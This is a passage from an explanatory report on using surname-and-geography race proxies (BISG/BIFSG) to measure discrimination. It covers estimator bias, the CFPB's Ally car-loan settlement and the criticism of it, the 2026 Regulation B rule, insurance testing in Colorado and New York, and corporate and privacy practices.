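When proxy errors were unrelated to the tool's errors, some racial differences in false positive rates remained even with a 20% error. When the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated, a 20% error made the ranges for all four groups overlap, so the differences might not be real. The smaller errors that the researchers had observed for their version of BIFSG caused little bias in either case. They left out Asian and multiracial women because they had no accurate figures on how common osteoporosis is in those groups.

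The researchers think unrelated errors are the more realistic assumption because they see no reason for osteoporosis to be linked to having an unusual name for one's group or living among people of other races. That assumption is harder to defend for lending, since BISG misses more Black people in richer areas. A lending auditor should therefore include correlated errors in the analysis, which may produce a wide range.

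### Asking a random sample about race

A random sample of people who report their race can replace these assumptions with measurements. The calculation below combines the sample with the rest of the file, using the earlier notation:

disparity = [Cov(*p*, *Y*) in the whole file + Cov(*A* − *p*, *Y*) in the sample] ÷ [P(*a*) × P(*b*)].

With calibrated probabilities, the first covariance gives the weighted estimate, and the second gives what that estimate leaves out. For surnames in Table C, the two parts are 24.3 and 5.7 points, which add up to the true 30. The formula also works if the probabilities are wrong, because *A* − *p* offsets any error in *p*.

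If a lender had many applicants in the same proportions as Table C, a random sample of 1,000 would estimate the disparity to within about 6 points with 95% confidence. Combining the sample with the full file would reduce the margin of error to a little under 5 points. Even the sample alone would give a much narrower range than −6 to 58 points.

Rare outcomes need much larger samples. The IRS would have audited only about five of 1,000 randomly chosen taxpayers. People who refuse to give their race may also differ from those who answer, which would bring back some of the original uncertainty.

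Elzayn and colleagues combined the two kinds of data differently. They used the North Carolina taxpayers with known race to fit a simple linear correction to the BIFSG probabilities, then recalculated the national estimates with the corrected probabilities. They show mathematically that such a correction can remove much of the bias caused by miscalibration. Their sample was large but not random, because it came from one state's registered voters and the matching procedure found a unique match for only 47% of them.

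### Whether a wide range is any use

A regulator deciding whether to sue a lender can do little with a range of −6 to 86 points, because the lender can point to the lower end and deny any disparity. Even a range that excludes zero may be too wide for setting compensation.

Kallus and colleagues reply that a wide range is a useful warning against drawing conclusions from poor data. A single estimate from the same records is no more certain, because it depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. The three estimates for Table C differ by more than 100 points, yet each could have a narrow margin of error.

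This is a good argument against relying on single estimates, but it does not help the regulator decide what to do. The tax study answers the objection better. Its range was wide, but even at its lower end, the IRS audited Black taxpayers almost three times as often as others, which was enough to justify looking into the selection algorithm.

Compensation is harder to determine, because the upper end of the tax study's gap is about 65% larger than the lower end. A regulator could base a demand on the lower end, but would first need evidence that the first covariance is positive for that lender. Reported race can provide that evidence for mortgages. For car loans and credit cards, the regulator would have to collect race data from a sample of borrowers or assume that the pattern in mortgages also applies.

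## How regulators and companies have used the estimates

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice used inferred race to set the amount of a settlement with Ally Financial, one of the largest US car lenders, and its bank. The companies agreed to pay $98 million, with $80 million for borrowers and $18 million as a penalty. The agencies called it the government's largest settlement over discrimination in car loans.

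### The case against Ally

Ally lent through more than 12,000 car dealers. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), Ally used its own risk model to set a "buy rate" for each applicant, the lowest interest rate at which it would normally take on the loan. The dealer could then charge the customer up to 2.5 percentage points more, or up to 2 points more on longer loans and loans to the riskiest borrowers. Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. Congress had barred the CFPB from regulating most car dealers, so the bureau acted against Ally, whose policy allowed the markups.

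The agencies analyzed more than 800,000 contracts that Ally bought in the year beginning April 2011. The table gives their findings, with the borrower counts extended to the end of 2013.

| Group | Extra markup compared with similar white borrowers | Extra interest per borrower | Borrowers overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 basis points | over $300 | about 100,000 |
| Hispanic | 20 basis points | over $200 | about 125,000 |
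| Asian or Pacific Islander | 22 basis points | over $200 | about 10,000 |

The CFPB relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it has unequal effects and no adequate business justification. The agency did not allege that Ally meant to discriminate. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings. In its settlement with the Justice Department (reproduced by CapEdge), Ally asserted that it had treated all its customers fairly.

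Ally proposed extra control variables, and the agencies rejected them. Baines and Courchane argued in an industry-funded study that controlling for income, credit score and whether borrowers shopped around would greatly reduce the gaps. The CFPB replied that such factors belonged in the buy rate, not the dealer's markup (Los Angeles Times, 2016). This reply is good for credit scores, because Ally had already priced the risk. It is weaker for shopping around, because a dealer may reduce the markup for a customer of any race who has a better offer elsewhere.

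### Probabilities for the gap, categories for the checks

Later papers disagree about whether the CFPB assigned each borrower to one group or used the probabilities themselves. The bureau's own documents show that it used the probabilities to estimate disparities. In the consent order, the CFPB states that it "used directly" the BISG probabilities in its models of dealer markup. In its 2014 paper on the method, it again says that it relies directly on the probabilities, unlike practitioners who apply a cutoff. It objected that an 80% cutoff would have undercounted the Hispanic applicants in its mortgage test by 25%, and that cutoffs could make differences between groups look smaller.

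Neither document gives the equation, but the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015) quotes an April 2013 draft CFPB memo that describes the assumption behind it. The assumption is that markups differ between groups because dealers, on average, treat people differently based on their group. This is close to the condition under which the slope in a probability regression is correct. That condition fails if dealers in mostly Black areas charge everyone more, and the slope then exaggerates the gap.

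Baines and Courchane had found an error that overstated disparities, by 87% for Black borrowers according to Auto Dealer Today. But they tested unadjusted mortgage rates, so their figure is little help in judging the size of any error in the disparities estimated for Ally's markups. Nobody has published a comparison of Ally's markups by reported race, because Ally had no record of borrowers' race.

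Paying compensation was a different task, because the agencies had to decide which individuals would get a check. Here they did sort people by their probabilities. Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB’s Auto-Lending Policies* (2016) describes three tiers:

- Borrowers with a high probability of belonging to one of the three groups would get a check unless they opted out.
- Borrowers with a moderate probability had to return a form to get one.
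- Borrowers whom the agencies had not identified could come forward themselves.

The Justice Department had wanted a simple threshold. Internal documents estimated that between 36,000 and 143,000 people would be eligible under that plan, according to American Banker's *House Republicans Demand CFPB, DOJ Halt Payouts from Ally's Settlement*. Under the tiered plan, the settlement administrator sent 419,669 letters. Of these, 218,457 asked the borrower to opt in, and borrowers returned 47.9% of those forms. The administrator eventually identified about 301,000 eligible borrowers and co-borrowers on about 235,000 loans, according to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*.

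A recent move could change a borrower's tier. The Los Angeles Times ran BISG on a Black woman named Jefferson who lived in Compton, California, and got a 97% probability that she was Black. At her two previous addresses, the probabilities were 69% and 63%. She had borrowed from another lender and was not part of any settlement, but someone like her might have received a check automatically at one address and a form to fill in at another.

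The consent order fixed the fund at $80 million regardless of how many people qualified, so a check sent to a white couple by mistake left less money for the other recipients and did not increase what Ally paid. The order also barred anyone from asking a court to review who was on the list.

### "Junk science" and the replies

The committee's Republican staff published three reports on the CFPB's car-lending cases, in November 2015, January 2016 and January 2017. The committee did not formally adopt the first or the third. The first has "junk science" in its subtitle, a phrase the committee's chairman, Jeb Hensarling, also used.

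One of its main statistics came from a lender that had tested BISG on its own mortgage records. The method identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants and 57 of every 100 Hispanic applicants, and only 54% of the people it labeled Black were Black. These results are poor, and worse than the CFPB's own with an 80% cutoff. But they measure how well BISG labels individuals, and the bureau did not label individuals when it estimated the gap in markups. The results are therefore better evidence against using BISG to choose who gets paid than against the bureau's estimate of the gap.

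The staff also found that CFPB officials had privately called their proxy less accurate for individuals than some commercial ones. The officials did not use those because lenders could not easily have copied a method based on nonpublic data to check themselves. Giving up some accuracy for this reason seems reasonable when a regulator wants lenders to monitor their own loans, but less so when it is about to accuse one of them of discrimination.

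A stronger criticism is that the estimated number of victims may be too high. The report cites figures showing that 19.0% of Black households own no vehicle, compared with 6.8% of white households, and that white households finance more of their car purchases. Unless BISG is adjusted for these differences, it probably overstates the number of Black people with car loans, as it did with mortgage applicants.

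In the second report, the staff argued that the CFPB had announced 235,000 victims and then designed the payment process to reach that figure. They pointed out that the Justice Department's threshold would have produced a far lower count. But a threshold misses many real members of a group, so the lower count does not prove that the original estimate was too high. It is also unsurprising that the number of letters greatly exceeded 235,000, because some loans had two borrowers and more than half of the people who got opt-in forms never returned them.

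The staff's complaint about verification was better founded. Borrowers only had to sign a statement that they belonged to one of the groups. They did not have to say which one, and the statement carried no warning about perjury. When the committee asked why, a CFPB official answered that the bureau was "not in a position to question self-identification of race". The Wall Street Journal found a white man in Alabama who had received a letter telling him to expect a check. Sam Gilford, a CFPB spokesman, told critics that the agency did not rely on BISG alone to determine settlements, because it also asked consumers to state their ethnicity. However, borrowers in the highest tier were paid even if they did not respond.

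Marc Elliott of RAND learned that the CFPB was using BISG when a friend emailed him about the settlement. He told the Los Angeles Times that the method was designed for large groups, and that deciding whether a particular person is Black is "an inherently harder question" than comparing diabetes rates between Black and white people. He mostly avoided taking sides in the dispute over car loans, but he said that finding a difference doesn't explain it, and that his own study of flu vaccination had also looked at factors such as how often patients saw a doctor.

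The CFPB later settled with the financing arms of Honda and Toyota. In 2018, Congress and the president canceled the bureau's 2013 bulletin warning car lenders about markups. The CFPB noted that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B were unchanged, so the cancellation did not affect the legal basis of the cases. That legal basis changed eight years later.

### The 2026 federal rule

In the first report, the staff also argued that Congress probably never meant the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to cover disparate impact, because the act has no phrase similar to one in the Fair Housing Act. The Fair Housing Act forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that such wording covers a policy's effects as well as its motive.

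The CFPB reached the same conclusion in a final rule published on April 22, 2026, which removes the references to an "effects test" from Regulation B. Under the new text, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special-purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups.

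The bureau had changed its practice before the rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in its spring 2026 report that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A gap estimated with BISG is not direct evidence of intent, so the bureau has little use for such estimates under its present policy, although the rule does not stop lenders from calculating them.

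Two nonprofit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued on May 27 together with two private consultancies. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the Act and beyond the bureau's authority, and that the bureau skipped required procedures. They also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that briefing runs into January 2027. The rule stays in force unless the court sets it aside.

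Disparate-impact liability still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. But the Fair Housing Act applies to lenders mainly through home loans, for which they already record applicants' race. Inferred race is most needed for car loans, credit cards and personal loans, where states are now the more likely enforcers.

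California may become one of them. On September 3, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that the legislature had passed a bill allowing the state to step up enforcement of antidiscrimination laws in lending and housing. A state that investigates car lenders will lack records of borrowers' race and ethnicity, as the CFPB did with Ally.

### Insurance tests in Colorado and New York

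Insurance regulators have gone further than lending regulators in writing down how a company should test itself. A Colorado law of 2021 forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected attributes. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurers:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG.
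2. It runs a regression to compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. The permitted controls are the type of policy, the amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. A second regression compares premiums per $1,000 of coverage.
3. It checks whether each difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.
4. If a significant difference is at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, the insurer has to find out which of its data sources contribute to it.

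A fixed list of control variables prevents an insurer from adding variables until a gap disappears. But the list leaves out health, which life insurers have an obvious reason to consider, so part of any gap may reflect differences in applicants' medical histories. Omitting health is easier to defend in a test that can lead only to further testing than in a finding of discrimination.

The proxy's errors can change whether an insurer passes the size cutoffs. Suppose an insurer approves white applicants 7 percentage points more often than Black applicants. If a quarter of the Black labels and a tenth of the white labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured gap is 7 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.10), or about 4.6 points, and the insurer passes. Errors can also make an insurer fail. In the North Carolina car-insurance data, labels made the Black-white gap 29% too large. The same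 overstatement would turn a 4% difference in premiums into 5.2%, which fails. Xin and colleagues still called the Colorado test a draft in 2026, so there is time to change the estimator.

New York's Department of Financial Services was less specific in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. The department expects insurers to check whether their AI systems and outside data have disproportionate adverse effects on protected classes. The check covers classes for which the insurer has data, or whose membership it can reasonably infer with accepted statistical methods. An insurer that finds such an effect should look for a legitimate reason and for a less discriminatory alternative. The department lists several measures insurers could use, including the ratio of two groups' rates of favorable outcomes, but leaves the choice of estimator to them.

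### Two lenders at the four-fifths line

The freedom to choose an estimator matters because a different one can reverse an audit's result. US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Lending law sets no such cutoff, but companies often apply the four-fifths rule to lending too.

Two hypothetical lenders each have 100 applicants in a rich neighborhood and 100 in a poor one. As in the earlier tables, group *a* makes up 70% of the applicants in the rich neighborhood and 30% in the poor one, and the auditor knows only where they live.

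The first lender approves 80% of *a* and 60% of *b* in the rich neighborhood, and 70% of *a* and 50% of *b* in the poor one. Its true approval rates are 77% for *a* and 53% for *b*, a ratio of 69%. The second lender ignores race and approves 90% of applicants in the rich neighborhood and 60% in the poor one. Its true rates are 81% and 69%, a ratio of 85%.

| Method | First lender | Second lender |
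|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 69%, fails | 85%, passes |
| Thresholded, 50% cutoff | 76%, fails | 67%, fails |
| Weighted | 90%, passes | 85%, passes |
| Probability regression | 49%, fails | 33%, fails |

For the first lender, the weighted estimator divides the 74 approvals in the rich neighborhood and the 56 in the poor one according to each group's share of the applicants. This gives approval rates of 68.6% for *a* and 61.4% for *b*, so the lender passes easily even though its approval rate for *a* is 20 points higher than for their neighbors in *b*. For the second lender, the thresholded estimator compares the two neighborhoods, and the lender fails. Both lenders fail under probability regression, which implies an impossible approval rate of 112.5% for *a* at the second.

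A company that is allowed to choose its estimator after seeing the results could choose weighting whenever its decision-makers treat neighbors differently. Regulators could prevent this by specifying the estimator in advance, or by requiring the company to report results from several estimators and explain why they differ.

### What companies do with their own users

The Ally case spread BISG through the lending industry. The compliance-software firm Wolters Kluwer quickly added BISG to its programs, and banks that issue credit cards and some online lenders began testing themselves with it. Outside finance, the health provider Kaiser Permanente uses it regularly. An executive there told the Los Angeles Times that colleagues doubted the method until Kaiser's own studies found its predictions reliable.

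Some technology companies have published descriptions of their systems. They differ in what they infer and in how they use it.

In 2020 Airbnb described a system for studying whether hosts reject guests because of race. It measures perceived race, because hosts see a guest's first name and photograph but don't know how the guest identifies. Staff at an outside partner use the names and photographs to label each person's perceived race. Airbnb keeps these labels apart from users' accounts and combines them with booking results only in a dataset that meets a standard called *p*-sensitive *k*-anonymity. Every record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others, and each set of matching records includes at least *p* different values for race. Someone who recognizes a user's booking history in the data therefore cannot be sure of that user's race.

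Human labels are probably better than BISG for Airbnb's question. They are based on what the host could see, and they are available for guests with names like Smith, which many Black and white people share. Anonymizing the data blurs some details, which reduces accuracy. In 2022 the company reported that guests labelers perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white.

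In 2024, LinkedIn described a system that uses probabilities of race or ethnicity to test whether its algorithms work equally well for different groups. The system combines BISG with a survey in which a small share of US members report their race or ethnicity. To protect members' privacy, it uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other their records. It then applies differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published totals to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's data were included. LinkedIn can also use the survey to correct the BISG estimates for its own membership, which most lenders can't do, though members who answer may differ from those who don't.

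Meta uses BISG both to measure how its systems deliver advertisements and to change that delivery. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, it built a program that compares the people who see an advertisement with the wider audience eligible to see it. Meta estimates the racial makeup of both groups with BISG and adds noise to the totals for privacy. If the two groups differ too much, the program adjusts how the advertisement competes for space. The settlement required Meta to bring the difference for estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less for 81% of housing advertisements by the end of 2023. Because the target is based on estimated race, errors in BISG can hide a remaining difference, as in the model by Greenwald and colleagues where a lender improves its figures without treating Black applicants equally.

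Researchers compared Uber riders' self-reported race with race inferred by several methods, according to *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*, a report on a 2023 conference by Appel, Borden and colleagues. One method used only names, another was BIFSG, and a third used the racial makeup of the places where riders began and ended their trips. The researchers then estimated racial differences in outcomes such as exposure to pollution. The estimated size of the differences varied by method, but for every outcome at least four of the five methods showed a difference in the same direction.

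Appel and colleagues recommend using several methods together for this reason. Disagreements between methods are also informative, since trip locations captured differences in pollution best, while names are better suited to detecting discrimination by someone who reacts to a name. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an input. For example, BISG, BIFSG and a location proxy all use location, so they can all exaggerate the same gap because of where people live.

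### Consent and misuse

None of the people in a BISG file agreed to have their race estimated, and few know about it. The woman from Compton found the idea "very weird", even though she thought she might have been overcharged for a car loan. Lockhart and colleagues object to the practice on similar grounds. Even a company that publishes only averages must first attach race probabilities to its customers' records, and it could later use those probabilities for something else.

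Misuse is easiest to imagine in lending and advertising. A lender could steer people with a high probability of being Black to a more expensive loan, or leave them out of an offer, without asking anyone's race. Regulation B's ban on asking would not stop this, because census tables are public and anyone with a list of names and addresses can run BISG. Forbidding fairness auditors to use it would do little to prevent discrimination. It would help more to keep the probabilities out of decision-making systems, limit who can see them and delete them after the audit. Airbnb's separation of race labels from user accounts is an example of such a safeguard.

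Asking people is the most direct alternative to inference. It respects how they describe themselves and removes inference errors for everyone who answers. Regulation B's self-test exception lets a lender ask, though few applicants may want to give their race to a company that is about to decide on their application. Asking after the decision, or through a separate survey firm, would reduce that worry. Response rates could still be low. About half of the people who were sent Ally's opt-in forms did not respond even though they were offered money, although some of them were not eligible. A random sample would need far fewer responses than a complete record.

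Companies can also buy data on ethnicity from brokers, who gather it mostly from public sources. But Appel and colleagues found that broker data typically left 15% to 25% of a sample without an assigned race, compared with 5% to 10% for BISG or BIFSG. The people in a broker's files have usually not been asked either.

A trusted intermediary can let auditors use recorded race or origin instead of inferring it, without revealing any individual's record to the company. The company sends its decisions to an organization that already holds the data, and that organization matches the two files and returns only group averages. The national statistics office did this in the audit of the Dutch student-finance agency.

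The arrangement needs an institution that people trust and a law that permits the matching. Researchers studying the mortgage interest deduction could not link tax returns to census records of race, and a private lender would probably find access even harder to get. An auditor who receives only totals cannot adjust for credit scores unless the intermediary runs the regression, and the intermediary may have to leave out very small groups so that nobody can identify their members. A well-designed survey may be easier to arrange for a single audit of a large lender, but when many lenders are checked regularly, one intermediary with legal access to race records could spare each of them from building its own file of guesses about race.
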